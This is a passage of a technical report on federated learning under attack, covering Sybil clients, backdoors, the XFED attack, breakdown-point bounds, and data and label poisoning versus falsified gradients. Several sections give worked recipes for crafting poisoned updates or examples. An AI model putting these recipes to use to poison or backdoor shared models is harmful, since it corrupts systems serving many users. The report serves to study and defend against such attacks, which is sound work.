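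An attacker may also get more than a proportional share of the updates, because selection is not uniform in practice. A phone can take part only while it is charging and on an unmetered network, and Xu and colleagues point out that the server has limited control over which phones qualify. An attacker who buys phones can leave them plugged in all day. Google limits this advantage with a timer that makes each phone wait before it can take part again. For Spanish in Spain, a 24-hour wait kept a phone's appearances at least 313 rounds apart, so a phone could contribute about ten times in 3,000 rounds. If the average honest phone took part twice, as in the Japanese run described earlier, the attacker's phones would have up to five times their proportional share of the updates.

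An attacker may not even need to buy phones, because in a Sybil attack one person joins a system under many false identities. *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* (2018) points out that federated learning gives every client equal influence, so someone with enough false clients can outweigh any number of honest ones. The survey *Threats and Defenses in Federated Learning Life Cycle* (2024) describes an early experiment with only ten honest clients, in which two false ones were enough to make a model read handwritten 1s as 7s. It also notes that systems which let clients join and leave freely are inherently open to Sybil attacks. *Sybil-based Virtual Data Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) describes a version in which a single malicious client creates others to amplify its effect.

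Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that a company can already keep out fake accounts. They argue that one that cannot keep out millions of them should fix that before it starts federated learning. The usual fix is attestation, a signed proof of what software a device is running. *Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (2019) explains that Google's training system relies on Android's attestation instead of user logins because its designers wanted phones to take part anonymously. *Project Florida* (2023), a platform for federated learning, also checks a device's integrity certificate before letting the device join a task.

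Attestation is meant to exclude emulated phones and phones with altered software. It does not stop someone from typing false text on a genuine phone, so at best each false identity costs as much as a cheap phone, and the prices in the table apply. Where anyone can join from an ordinary computer without attestation, an identity costs almost nothing and percentages of attackers are meaningless.

*Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* also proposes a defence, FoolsGold, which gives less weight to clients whose updates resemble one another, on the theory that false clients with a common aim will send similar updates. Mouri and colleagues later found that it did poorly against a few attackers and against many, but better against numbers in between.

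### Backdoors that survive realistic conditions

Shejwalkar and colleagues deliberately left out backdoors and studied attacks on overall accuracy instead, because those attacks affect every user. Their survey of the literature suggests that the omitted attacks are harder to defend against. They cite one attack in which a single malicious client made a model misclassify a chosen example every time, and another that planted a backdoor despite leading defences, using only false labels. They add that false labels of this kind don't affect overall accuracy, even in an unprotected system. An operator who monitored only overall accuracy would therefore miss the attack.

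Chen and colleagues tested backdoors under more realistic conditions than usual. Their software, TFLlib, simulates 100 clients. In each round, the server picks ten of them and averages their updates without any defence. They ran it on two sets of images, two of text and two of tabular records, and varied the share of malicious clients from 1% to 10%. In the idealised version, all clients had similar data, equal computing power and reliable connections. In the realistic version, data differed between clients, slow devices trained for less time, and some updates never arrived. The researchers also averaged attack success over the final tenth of training, rather than reporting only the last round, to exclude attacks that worked only briefly.

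Under ideal conditions several attacks succeeded almost every time on many of the datasets. Under realistic ones the results varied widely:

- On Texas100, a set of hospital discharge records, three of the four attacks they tried lost much of their force. These were model replacement, which enlarges one client's update until it dominates the average; DBA, which splits the trigger among several clients; and Neurotoxin, which places the backdoor in parameters that later training rarely changes.
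- The fourth attack, EdgeCase, remained effective on the same records. It targets unusual inputs that hardly ever occur in honest data.
- On the shopping records, DBA did well at one particular share of attackers, but the model's ordinary accuracy collapsed at the same point, so an operator would have noticed.
- On CIFAR-10 and on both sets of text, news articles and film reviews, several attacks still succeeded most of the time.

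More attackers did not always do more damage. Realistic conditions thus make backdoors less reliable but do not remove them. The attack that held up best on hospital records exploits the scarcity of honest data about rare inputs, the same weakness that let attacks get past norm bounds in the RoFL experiments. The failure of model replacement is weaker evidence, because that attack depends on enlarging updates, which the researchers' definition of a realistic attacker excludes.

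However, the smallest share of attackers the study can represent is one client in 100, which is 100 times the share that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic for falsified updates. It does not show whether a backdoor would survive with one attacker in 10,000 clients. TFLlib also includes attacks on overall accuracy, but the researchers published no results for them.

Three of the fourteen platforms that Chen and colleagues surveyed offer a defence. They are IBM's, Alibaba's and Flower, which comes from a university, and all three offer Krum. The other eleven, including those of Google, Microsoft, Huawei and ByteDance, list none. Chen and colleagues attribute this to how complex researchers' proposed methods are and how much computation they need. However, twelve of the fourteen platforms support differential privacy, which usually involves clipping, so their users may have some protection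 that the survey does not count. The survey also covers what the software offers, which may differ from what a company has switched on, and several of the platforms are only simulators for research.

### Attackers who never communicate

Part of the cost argument concerns coordination. In most strong attacks, the malicious clients exchange information and agree on a common false update, which in practice requires a central machine to direct them. Firewalls can detect that traffic, and the whole attack fails if somebody shuts the machine down. Mouri and colleagues designed XFED to work without any communication. Each malicious client computes an honest update $u$ from its own data and then pushes in the opposite direction:

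$$u' = u - \mu\,\frac{u}{\lVert u \rVert}$$

The distance $\mu$ has to be large enough to do harm but small enough to pass for honest variation. The attacker estimates it from how much the global model has changed in recent rounds, taking the median change plus four times the typical deviation from it. Suppose the model has a single parameter, and its last three changes were 1.8, 2 and 2.3. The median is 2 and the typical deviation is 0.2, so $\mu$ is 2.8. An attacker whose honest update would be 2 subtracts $\mu$ and sends −0.8. Other attackers do the same with their own data, and their false updates point in roughly the same direction because honest updates do.

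In one test, 10,000 clients held shopping records, the server picked 100 per round, and 20% of the clients were malicious. Without an attack, accuracy was about 75% under plain averaging and within a few points of that under the other rules. The XFED attack lowered accuracy by 71 percentage points under plain averaging, 45 under the median and 40 under MultiKrum, but by only three under FLTrust, which compares updates with the server's own reference data. On handwritten digits, 5% of clients being malicious was enough to defeat five of the defences.

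Mouri and colleagues conclude that plain averaging is not enough to protect real systems. They recommend FLTrust where the server can collect reference data, and otherwise MultiKrum, as long as fewer than 20% of clients are malicious. Their results do not contradict those of Shejwalkar and colleagues, because Mouri and colleagues never tested with fewer than 1% malicious clients. They also did not test clipping by itself.

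XFED makes an attack easier to run, since malware could spread to many phones and then act on each one independently. But the malware must still take control of the training software on each phone, and controlling a fifth of a million-phone system means doing this on 200,000 phones. The attack also assumes that each malicious client receives the global model round after round. A hospital receives it that often, but a phone that takes part in only two of 3,000 rounds cannot track recent changes to the model.

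Another attack is harder to detect but also needs more malicious clients than deployed systems are likely to have. *BadSampler* (Liu, Wang and Yuan, 2024) uses only true examples with correct labels. The malicious client trains on the examples that the model finds hardest, which makes the global model forget what it had learned. This reduced accuracy by up to 9% even under the FLTrust defence, in experiments that allowed up to 10% of clients to be malicious.

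### Hospitals and banks

Randomly selecting clients doesn't protect a group of ten hospitals, because all ten take part in every round. One malicious member is 10% of the clients, 1,000 times the share that Shejwalkar and colleagues allow for falsified updates on phones. They still think the danger is small, because members have signed contracts, have professionals maintain their software, and risk prosecution if they cheat. An outsider would have to break into a member's systems and stay there throughout training, whereas the well-known data breaches were brief and only copied information.

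They therefore tested only poisoned data in this setting, with 50 institutions holding customer records and a small share of those customers acting maliciously. Plain averaging withstood the attack whether the malicious customers were spread across all the institutions or concentrated in a few. The researchers attribute this to honest customers far outnumbering malicious ones within each institution in the first case, and to honest institutions far outnumbering compromised ones in the second.

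The argument about contracts applies to deliberate sabotage but not to mistakes. A hospital whose software mixes up two units of measurement sends wrong updates in every round without breaking a contract, and in a group of ten, those updates make up a tenth of the total. Professional maintenance makes such errors rarer but cannot rule them out. It is therefore reasonable to assume that one or two clients in ten are faulty in small groups, even if nobody is hostile. These groups are also best able to use the more computationally demanding aggregation rules, which are slow only when there are thousands of updates to compare.

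### Few reports from real systems

None of Shejwalkar et al., Chen et al. or Mouri et al. describes an actual attack on a deployed federated system. Mouri et al. give a hypothetical, step-by-step account of how malware could poison Gboard. They compare this malware with real examples such as Triada and Joker, which infected Android phones for other purposes.

The lack of reported attacks could mean that such attacks are not worth the trouble, or that successful ones went undetected. Small losses of accuracy are easy to miss, and secure aggregation prevents the server from looking for suspicious updates afterwards. People do poison training data when contributing is easy. They needed only a Twitter account to poison Tay, an email address for Gmail's spam filter, and a file to upload for VirusTotal.

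## How much honest clients may differ before guarantees fail

Guerraoui's group proves its guarantees for honest clients with similar data. El-Mhamdi and colleagues object that the users of a large model are not similar. Neither side disputes the other's theorems, so the question is how much honest clients can differ before a guarantee fails.

Suppose 100 clinics train a model together and ten of them are Byzantine. One parameter matters only for a rare disease. Eighty clinics have never treated the disease, so their gradients for that parameter are always zero. Ten clinics pull the parameter towards 0, and the last ten pull it equally hard towards 1,000. If the clinics pulling towards 0 are Byzantine, the right value is 1,000. If the other ten are Byzantine, the right value is 0. The server receives the same messages in both cases, so it must settle on the same value, which is at least 500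 away from the right one in at least one case.

If the second group pulled towards a million, the error would be at least 500,000. More rounds or a better aggregation rule would not help, because the argument holds whatever the server does with the messages. Ninety of the 100 clinics are honest, but 80 of those have no information about the disease, so the server would need information from outside the messages, such as reference data on the disease, to tell which group is honest.

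### Two numbers for difference

Theorists used to assume that heterogeneity stays below a fixed limit $G^2$ for every possible model. Allouah and colleagues show in *Robust Distributed Learning* that even linear regression violates this. If one client's gradient is $w$ and another's is zero, each lies $w/2$ from the mean, and the squared distance $w^2/4$ grows without limit as $w$ does. They use a looser condition called $(G,B)$-gradient dissimilarity, which lets honest clients differ more when their mean gradient is large:

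$$\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{i\in H}\lVert \nabla F_i(w)-\nabla F_H(w)\rVert^2 \;\le\; G^2 + B^2\,\lVert \nabla F_H(w)\rVert^2$$

$G$ measures the disagreement that remains at the best model for the honest clients as a group, where their mean gradient is zero. It is large when clients need different models. $B$ measures how fast the disagreement can grow with the mean gradient. It is large when a parameter strongly affects the loss of a few clients and barely affects the loss of the rest.

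The clinics are an extreme case of the second kind. In either world, ten of the 90 honest clinics have some gradient $g$ and 80 have zero. The mean is $g/9$, and the average squared distance from it is $8g^2/81$, which is eight times the squared mean. So $G$ is 0 and $B^2$ is 8. In general, if only $f$ honest clients, the same number as there are Byzantine clients, supply the whole honest gradient, $B^2$ equals $n/f-2$.

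### The breakdown point and the error below it

Solving $B^2 = n/f-2$ for the Byzantine share gives $f/n = 1/(2+B^2)$. Allouah and colleagues proved that this is the breakdown point: at or above it, no algorithm can guarantee any finite error for all problems with the given $G$ and $B$. Below it, no algorithm can guarantee an excess honest loss smaller than

$$\frac{f\,G^2}{8\mu\,\bigl(n-(2+B^2)f\bigr)}$$

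Here $\mu$ is a lower limit on the curvature of the average honest loss. At a distance $d$ from the best model, the loss is at least $\mu d^2/2$ above its minimum. When $\mu$ is small, the loss can be nearly flat around the best model, so a slight error in the gradient can move the model a long way and the bound is larger.

The table shows how the part of this bound that depends on $f$, $n$ and $B$ grows when ten of 100 clients are Byzantine.

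| $B^2$ | Byzantine share must be below | Factor $f/(n-(2+B^2)f)$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.125 |
| 4 | 16.7% | 0.25 |
| 6 | 12.5% | 0.5 |
| 7 | 11.1% | 1 |
| 8 | 10% | no guarantee |

With five Byzantine clients instead of ten, the factor at $B^2=8$ would be only 0.1. Adding or removing a few attackers has a much larger effect near the breakdown point than elsewhere.

The proof uses the same two worlds, except that the indifferent clients have a weak preference for 0. Above the breakdown point, this preference can weaken and the two rival values can move apart without limit while the honest clients still satisfy the condition on $G$ and $B$. Below it, the condition on $B$ keeps the preference strong enough that the error stays finite.

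Allouah and colleagues also proved what gradient descent can achieve if the server uses a rule with robustness coefficient $\kappa$, the ratio of squared error to honest variance introduced earlier. If $\kappa B^2<1$, the excess loss after $T$ rounds is at most

$$\frac{\kappa G^2}{2\mu(1-\kappa B^2)} + e^{-\frac{\mu}{L}(1-\kappa B^2)T}\bigl(F_H(w_0)-F^*\bigr)$$

With the smallest possible coefficient, $f/(n-2f)$, the first term is exactly four times the lower bound, and the condition $\kappa B^2<1$ gives the same breakdown point. Allouah and colleagues know of no rule that achieves this coefficient, however. Nearest-neighbour mixing comes within a constant factor of it, so the error has the right order, but training can fail with a smaller share of Byzantine clients. If ten of 100 clients are Byzantine, a rule with twice the minimum coefficient has a guarantee only for $B^2$ below 4 instead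 of 8. If two of ten clients are Byzantine, the breakdown point allows any $B^2$ below 3, but MultiKrum's coefficient is at least 1.33, so its guarantee requires $B^2$ below 0.75 at best.

The second term shrinks more slowly as $\kappa B^2$ approaches 1, so Byzantine clients may also delay training. It is an open question whether this delay occurs with every method.

### Tests near the limit

In one experiment, Allouah and colleagues trained a linear regression with seven honest clients, each holding a single data point, and three Byzantine clients. They tried four attacks, including *A Little Is Enough* and one in which the attackers copy an honest client. The server used the trimmed mean with mixing, and training succeeded over 40,000 steps despite the attacks.

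Theories with a uniform limit on heterogeneity could not explain this, because regression violates that limit. The new theory only partly explains it. With three of ten clients Byzantine, a guarantee requires $B^2$ below 1.33. For convex losses, the paper's general estimate is $B^2 = 2L_{\max}/\mu - 1$, where $L_{\max}$ is the largest curvature of any honest client's loss. This estimate is below 1.33 only if $L_{\max}$ exceeds $\mu$ by less than 17%, which is unlikely for clients with one data point each. The run probably succeeded because the data were easier than the worst case.

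Training was harder on handwritten digits, where ten honest clients each held a different digit and between one and nine Byzantine clients reversed their updates. Krum, the trimmed mean and two kinds of median, all with mixing, failed once more than a quarter of the clients were Byzantine, which is the breakdown point for $B^2=2$. An honest majority was not enough for these four rules, but their failure does not prove that every rule would fail.

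In a larger regression test with 20 honest clients, the upper bound predicted how the error grew with the number of attackers, especially when there were few. When attackers made up more than a quarter of the clients, the bound was useless because the predicted error exceeded the loss of the untrained model.

### How differences change during training

A fixed $B$ has to cover every possible model, including ones that training never visits. Toso, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *On the Gradient Heterogeneity Dynamics of Adversarially Robust Federated Regression*, instead followed the differences among honest gradients from round to round. In their setting, each client draws $\tau$ new examples every round. For linear regression, they proved that the average dissimilarity over $T$ rounds is at most of the order of

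$$\Gamma + \frac{c_1}{\tau} + \frac{c_2}{\tau}\cdot\frac{F_H(w_0)-F^*}{T}$$

if logarithms are left out. $\Gamma$ is the average squared distance between the true models of two honest clients, and it stays the same throughout training. The second term comes from noisy labels and shrinks with more examples. The third comes from starting far from the best model, and it fades as training goes on.

Here $c_2/\tau$ plays the role of $B^2$, so clients can make it as small as they like by using more examples per round. The condition $\kappa B^2<1$ then sets a minimum number of examples. The guarantee holds for any fixed $\kappa$ once clients have enough data, although an error proportional to $\kappa\,\Gamma$ remains. Toso and colleagues obtained a similar result for some nonlinear models.

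This result does not contradict the breakdown point, because the theorem excludes the hard case. It assumes that every client's inputs vary equally in all directions, which gives all the clients' losses the same underlying curvature. The clinics' losses have very different curvatures, because most clinics have no data on the parameter they disagree about. The theorem also requires new examples from each client in every round, and the minimum number grows at least as fast as the square of the number of input features. Ignoring constants, 100 features require about 10,000 new examples per client per round, which a hospital with a fixed set of records cannot supply.

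### What honest minorities lose

A rule that gives less weight to unusual updates also gives less weight to honest clients with unusual data, such as a clinic that treats a rare disease or a phone whose owner writes in dialect. Malkani (2026), in *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?*, measured this effect on medical data covering heart disease at four hospitals, breast cancer survival in six regions and skin lesions at six centres, keeping each site's records together. Malkani calculated each client's influence on the combined update relative to its share in a plain average.

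In runs with no attackers, the two medians, the trimmed mean and centred clipping generally gave a client less influence the further its update lay from the combined result. In the heart data, the outlier was Switzerland, the smallest hospital, with 30 training patients, and it had about half to two thirds of its normal influence. In the skin data, the outlier was the largest centre, which held 53% of the images. The medians more than halved its influence and gave the smallest centre over one and a half times its normal influence. Under the geometric median, accuracy at the smallest centre rose from 77% to 91%, but accuracy across all centres, with each diagnosis counting equally, fell from 49.6% to 44.2%.

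Less influence did not always mean worse predictions. In the heart data, the median halved Switzerland's influence, yet accuracy at the worst-served hospital rose from 66.6% to 69.8%. The damage was greater when clients were weighted by how much data they had. Engineers often prefer this weighting because it raises average accuracy. In the heart data, the weighted median gave Switzerland no influence, and accuracy at the worst-served hospital was 58.8%, compared with 63.0% under weighted averaging. In the skin data, the weighted median returned only the update from the centre with 53% of the images, and accuracy at the second-largest centre fell from 74% to 43%. Malkani advises using such weights only after the rule has decided which updates or values to keep.

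Malkani also left each hospital out of training in turn and tested the resulting model on that hospital's patients. Accuracy on those patients fell by up to 34 percentage points in the heart data and up to 42 in the skin data. A rule that rejected a hospital's update in every round could do similar harm.

Attackers can harm the same hospitals further. In the heart data, a false update one standard deviation from the honest mean made the worst-served honest hospital lose 9.5 points when updates were combined by taking their median, but only 0.3 with plain averaging. All these results come from linear models in very small groups, so the effects may differ in size for neural networks.

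### Mixing, clustering and personal models

One response is to make updates more alike before combining them. Nearest-neighbour mixing does this, but its benefit is proven only for small shares of attackers. An older method, bucketing, first averages random groups of updates. Wang, Sheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* that with groups of two, the tolerable share of attackers can fall from 50% to 25%, because each attacker may spoil a different pair. Small federations can hardly use bucketing, because it needs more than twice as many groups as attackers. Four hospitals form only two pairs, too few for even one attacker. The two-worlds argument applies to both methods, since both use only the messages that the server receives.

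Aggregation rules also differ in how they treat updates that remain far from the rest. Centred clipping shortens them, so distant attackers keep some influence, and Wang and colleagues proved that the resulting error grows with the variance among honest clients. Their own rule ignores every update beyond a threshold. In an example with ten honest and nine false updates, it found the honest mean, while clipping settled on a different point. But it would also ignore an honest clinic beyond the threshold, whereas clipping would leave that clinic some influence. In Malkani's tests without attackers, unweighted clipping stayed within 0.2 points of plain averaging on the cancer and skin data and did 2.5 points better on the heart data.

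With clustering, the server groups similar clients, such as users who write in the same dialect, and trains a separate model for each group. But attackers can choose which group to resemble. If 20 of 1,000 phone users write in a dialect, 30 attackers who imitate it make up 3% of all clients but 60% of that group. Wang and colleagues note that one clustering scheme was proposed without an analysis of its breakdown point.

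Personal models divide the network into shared and private parts, rather than dividing the clients into groups. In *Byzantine-Robust Federated Representation Learning*, Toso, Anderson and colleagues (2026) let all clients share the layers that turn an input into useful features, called the representation. Each client keeps its own final layer, or head, which turns the features into predictions. For example, two schools may need different formulas for predicting exam results but still agree on which facts about a pupil are useful. In every round, each client first fits its head to its own data, then computes a gradient for the shared layers and sends the server a running average of its gradients. The server combines the clients' averages with a robust rule.

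If one representation suits every honest client, their gradients for the shared layers become more alike as training improves that representation. Toso and colleagues proved that heterogeneity then causes no permanent error, and that the other errors shrink with more rounds or more data.

Each round of the experiments included 50 honest and five Byzantine clients. On CIFAR-10 photographs, where each client had only two of the ten classes, average accuracy on clients' own test images was about 47% with one shared model and 88% with personal heads when attackers copied an honest client. On handwritten characters divided by writer, average accuracy was between 70% and 73% with one shared model and about 92% with personal heads. The CIFAR-10 comparison favors personal heads because, if a client's test images come from the same two classes as its training images, a head that merely guesses between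 those classes scores about 50%. On exam results from 139 schools, the gain was smaller, with a mean squared error of 0.63 for personal heads and 0.65 to 0.77 for one shared model. None of these comparisons measures how much clients gain over training alone.

The proof also assumes that training starts close to the right representation and that $\kappa$ is small enough. Its error bound is informative only if each client has more examples than the representation has parameters, and few clients training a large neural network have that many. Personal heads cannot supply features that the shared layers lack. If recognising a rare disease requires a new feature, the clinics that treat it must still change the shared layers, and the server may discount their updates because they are unusual.

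### Measuring which side of the bound a system is on

Allouah and colleagues give an equivalent form of the $(G,B)$ condition that is easier to measure:

$$\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{i\in H}\lVert \nabla F_i(w)\rVert^2 \;\le\; G^2 + (1+B^2)\,\lVert \nabla F_H(w)\rVert^2$$

For each model $w$ it tests, the server needs only the average squared length of the gradients and the squared length of their mean. Secure aggregation could supply both if each client included one extra number in its upload, the squared length of its gradient.

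Suppose the honest clients' gradients have an average squared length of 2 at a model where their mean is zero, and 52 at another model where the mean's squared length is 10. Then $G^2=2$ and $B^2=4$ fit both measurements, and the guarantee requires fewer than one Byzantine client in six. Other pairs also fit, since a larger $G^2$ allows a smaller $B^2$. Allouah and colleagues measured a digit classifier at 101 points on a straight line from the best model to a very distant one, then chose the pair with the lowest error bound. One line is a tiny part of the space of possible models, so the true $B$ may be larger. Measuring dissimilarity only at the starting model is simpler and can be done before training. The guarantee in *Byzantine-Robust and Differentially Private Federated Optimization under Weaker Assumptions* (2026) requires a limit on dissimilarity only at that model, though a large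 value there still weakens the paper's convergence bound.

The server also does not know which clients are honest. If the group is small and the server can see each client's gradient, it can repeat the calculation for every possible set of $n-f$ honest clients. Ten hospitals with at most two Byzantine members give 45 sets. The true honest set is one of them, so values of $G$ and $B$ that fit all 45 also fit the honest hospitals at the models tested. An attacker can only make the result look worse than it is. With millions of phones, this is impractical, and the operator would need a trial with participants it trusts.

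Repeating the measurement with twice as many examples per client would help separate chance differences from lasting ones. The part caused by random sampling should fall by about half. The rest comes from differences between the clients' data and will remain even if they collect more.

These averages do not show which clients are worse off. To identify them, an operator could use the cosine measure that Xiao and colleagues use to decide how strongly to correct each update. It compares the update's direction with a reference direction, which can be a running average of earlier updates. The server then needs no trusted examples to calculate the reference, but attackers can influence it. A client whose updates point far from the reference in every round may be hostile or merely unusual, and a robust rule is likely to discount its updates either way. Malkani recommends checking the model's accuracy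 on each hospital's own validation data, which would show whether the discount is harming that hospital's patients.

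## Whether bad data can do as much harm as falsified updates

Most of the theorems so far assume that a Byzantine client can send any update, including one that no data could produce. Annotators and people typing on phones can only supply examples, and attested computation can impose the same limit on other clients. How much this limit protects the model depends on what an attacker can put into an example.

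### One example can produce any gradient

Linear regression predicts a label $y$ as $a \cdot x$, where $x$ holds the example's features and $a$ the model's parameters. If the loss is half the squared error, the example's gradient is

$$(a\cdot x - y)\,x$$

The first factor is the error, a single number, and the second is the feature vector. An attacker who wants the gradient to equal some vector $g$ can set $x = g$ and $y = a\cdot g - 1$, which makes the error exactly 1. Hoang uses this to prove that under plain averaging a single example can make training end at any model the attacker likes.

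Suppose three honest examples all have $x=1$ and $y=2$, so the fitted slope is 2, and the attacker wants a slope of 5. At that slope each honest example has a gradient of 3, which makes 9 in total. The attacker needs a gradient of −9 to cancel them, so the false example is $x=-9$ and $y = 5\cdot(-9)-1 = -46$. The slope fitted to all four examples is

$$\frac{\sum xy}{\sum x^2} = \frac{3\cdot 2 + 414}{3 + 81} = 5$$

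Against 3,000 honest examples, the attacker would need $x=-9{,}000$ and $y=-45{,}001$, which even a crude check would catch. Hoang points out that limits on the features, such as the fixed range of pixel values in an image, prevent an attacker from producing whatever gradient they choose with one example. In linear regression the label needs a limit too, because the example (1, 14) also gives a slope of 5, even though only its label is unusual.

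If features must lie between −1 and 1 and labels between −10 and 10, one false example can raise the slope from 2 to at most 4. With 3,000 honest examples, the attacker needs 1,800 false ones to raise the slope to 5. Hoang expects the attack on robust rules described earlier to still work under such limits, because it relies on the direction of the poisoned gradients rather than their length.

### From a false gradient to a false dataset

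In *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks*, Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022) proved that for some problems bad data can achieve whatever falsified gradients can. In their setting each client $i$ has its own model $\theta_i$, and the server keeps a global model $\rho$. Training minimises

$$\sum_{i} \Bigl( F_i(\theta_i) + \lambda\,\lVert \rho - \theta_i\rVert^2 \Bigr)$$

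where $F_i$ is the client's loss, added up over its examples. The second term keeps the clients' models close to the global one, which ends up at their mean.

An attacker who falsifies gradients and eventually settles on one gradient $g$ could get the same result with data, in two steps:

1. The attacker works out which local model would honestly produce $g$. With the formula above, it is $\rho - g/(2\lambda)$.
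2. The attacker collects ordinary inputs and labels them as that model would. With enough of these examples, correct training arrives at that model and sends $g$.

Suppose ten honest clients have plenty of data with a slope of 2, and an attacker wants a global slope of 5. The attacker's model needs a slope of 35, because (10 × 2 + 35)/11 = 5, so the attacker labels every input $x$ with $35x$. With 1,000 honest clients, the attacker's model would need a slope of 3,005.

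The proof requires convex losses, a constant learning rate and a false gradient that converges. A client with enough honest data must also always be able to recover its own preferred model, which Farhadkhani and colleagues proved for linear and logistic regression. The proof sets no limit on how many examples the attacker supplies or how extreme they are. In linear regression one example is enough, but its features grow in proportion to the number of clients and its label in proportion to the square of that number. If the attacker keeps the features at a normal size, the number of examples needed grows with the square of the number of clients. A cap on examples per client, like the one discussed for phones, would therefore remove a freedom that the proof assumes the attacker has.

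They tested the attack on MNIST digits with a linear classifier and ten honest clients, who held 60,000 images between them. The attacker wanted the model to classify every 0 as a 1, every 1 as a 2 and so on, and succeeded with 2,000 artificial images close to the boundary between two classes, where a label reveals most about the model. Many of these images had pixel values outside the normal range, and an attack restricted to that range needed far more images. When the researchers replaced the squared distance in the formula with the plain distance, which limits the length of any client's gradient, the original gradient attack failed.

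Because of the equivalence, impossibility results such as the earlier bound with the factor $f/(n-f)$ also apply to poisoned data. If ten of 100 clients are malicious, no method can guarantee that the global model will differ from the average of the honest clients' models by less than a ninth of the largest difference between two honest clients' models, even if all 100 clients compute correctly.

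### Images that imitate false gradients

The theorem does not cover neural networks. Swapping two neurons changes a network's parameters but not its predictions, so a client's data cannot single out one preferred model. The theorem can still apply to a network's last layer if the other layers stay fixed and the attacker can create inputs that those layers turn into the features the attack needs.

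*Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning* (Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier, 2024) tests attacks on whole networks trained on CIFAR-10 photographs. The attacker sees the current model and adds new images to every training batch. At each step the attacker computes a harmful gradient, then adjusts the pixels of the added images until their average gradient resembles it. The technique comes from privacy attacks, which reconstruct a client's images from its update. In a privacy attack a matching image certainly exists, because the client trained on it, but in a poisoning attack there may not be one, since an image has only 3,072 values to adjust and the main network had 1.6 million parameters.

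Under ordinary gradient descent with plain averaging, accuracy stayed at about 10%, the level of random guessing, when 1% of each batch was falsified gradients. Images could do the same damage, but less reliably. When 1% of each batch was images imitating the *A Little Is Enough* attack, three of four training runs collapsed. Images imitating two other attacks at most slowed training slightly.

MultiKrum also failed to filter out most of the poisoned images. The server had set it to tolerate 10% false gradients, but when only 5% of the images were poisoned, it accepted 91% of the poisoned ones, and accuracy fell sharply.

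The results were different with Adam, a common variant of gradient descent that rescales each step. With 20% of the images poisoned, the network's best accuracy fell only from 67% to between 61% and 63%, although reaching it took 17 to 34 passes through the data instead of four. Falsifying just 1% of the gradients still reduced accuracy to 10%. The accuracy of a second type of network, a small vision transformer, did collapse under Adam when enough images were poisoned. Forcing each poisoned image to stay close to a real one weakened the attack.

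Bouaziz and colleagues conclude from their experiments on neural networks that poisoned data can cause the same range of harm as falsified gradients but succeeds less often. Bareilles and colleagues, two of whom also worked on these experiments, cite them together with the equivalence theorem as suggesting that the two kinds of attack are equivalent, but for neural networks the evidence supports only the weaker conclusion. The attacker in the experiments also needs the model's parameters at every step and the chance to submit new images each time. Someone who publishes a web page has neither, and earlier attacks that fixed the poisoned data in advance lowered the overall accuracy of neural networks only slightly.

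### Attackers who can change only the labels

An annotator cannot choose the images, which is a severe restriction in classification. In softmax regression, which extends logistic regression to several classes, an example's gradient is its features multiplied by the difference between the predicted probabilities and the label. Because the probabilities lie between 0 and 1 and a label can only name one of the classes, a false label cannot make the gradient more than twice as long as the feature vector. Linear regression has no such limit, which is why the label 14 in the earlier example could have such a large effect.

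*Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024) shows how this affects the choice of aggregation rule. Let $A$ be the largest distance between a poisoned client's gradient and the honest mean, and $\xi$ the largest distance between an honest client's gradient and that mean. If a share $\delta$ of clients is poisoned, the plain mean of all gradients is $1-\delta$ times the honest mean plus $\delta$ times the poisoned mean, so it differs from the honest mean by at most $\delta A$.

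They proved that after long training the average squared honest gradient is at most of the order of $\delta^2A^2$. No method that treats all clients alike can guarantee less than the order of

$$\delta^2\,\min(A^2,\,\xi^2)$$

When honest clients differ so much that $\xi$ is about as large as $A$, the two expressions agree, and no other rule can beat the plain mean by more than a constant factor.

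Robust rules can do worse than the plain mean because they discard information that only one honest client has. Suppose nine honest clients each hold a different class, and each sends 1 for its own parameter and 0 for the other eight. The honest mean is 1/9 for every parameter. A tenth client with false labels sends −1 for the first parameter and 0 for the rest. The plain mean is then 0 for the first parameter and 0.1 for the others, so the model learns eight of the nine classes. The median and the trimmed mean are 0 for all nine parameters, so the model learns nothing. Their squared error, measured from the honest mean, is about eight times that of the plain mean. If the tenth client instead falsified its update and sent −1,000 for the first parameter, the plain mean would be far worse than either robust rule.

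Peng and colleagues trained small neural networks on MNIST with ten clients, one of which could change a label $b$ to $9-b$. They compared the plain mean with four robust rules, including two not yet described in this report. FABA repeatedly discards the update furthest from the mean, and LFighter sorts updates into clusters and discards the smaller, denser one. A lower $\beta$ in the table means the clients' data differ more.

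| Differences between clients | False labels at one client | Plain mean | Centred clipping | Trimmed mean | FABA | LFighter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small ($\beta=5$) | all | 94% | 94% | 94% | 94% | 94% |
| Large ($\beta=0.1$) | all | 83% | 83% | 81% | 94% | 94% |
| Larger ($\beta=0.03$) | all | 83% | 82% | 75% | 74% | 94% |
| Extreme ($\beta=0.01$) | all | 85% | 83% | 73% | 77% | 82% |
| Extreme ($\beta=0.01$) | none | 95% | 92% | 80% | 87% | 87% |

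The plain mean was best in the extreme case, but LFighter was about 11 percentage points better at $\beta=0.1$ and $\beta=0.03$. The paper's title therefore overstates the experimental results. In softmax regression on similar data, the plain mean was clearly the worst rule.

The last row is the strongest evidence for the plain mean. Without an attack, the trimmed mean was 14 points less accurate than the plain mean, whereas a client whose labels were all false lowered the plain mean's accuracy by about 10 points. When that client falsified 60% of its labels, the plain mean stayed at about 94% accuracy on every split. This fits the small losses that Shejwalkar and colleagues measured for plain averaging under data poisoning, although here one client in ten was poisoned instead of one in 1,000.

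### Networks without a server

Some groups of clients train without a server. Each client sends its model to its neighbours in a network and combines the models it receives with its own. Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Topology-Independent Robustness of the Weighted Mean under Label Poisoning Attacks*, extended the result to this case. Clients take a weighted mean, with weights chosen so that every client has equal influence across the whole network. If a tenth of the clients are poisoned, they have a tenth of the influence, however the network is connected, and the error is again of the order of $\delta^2A^2$.

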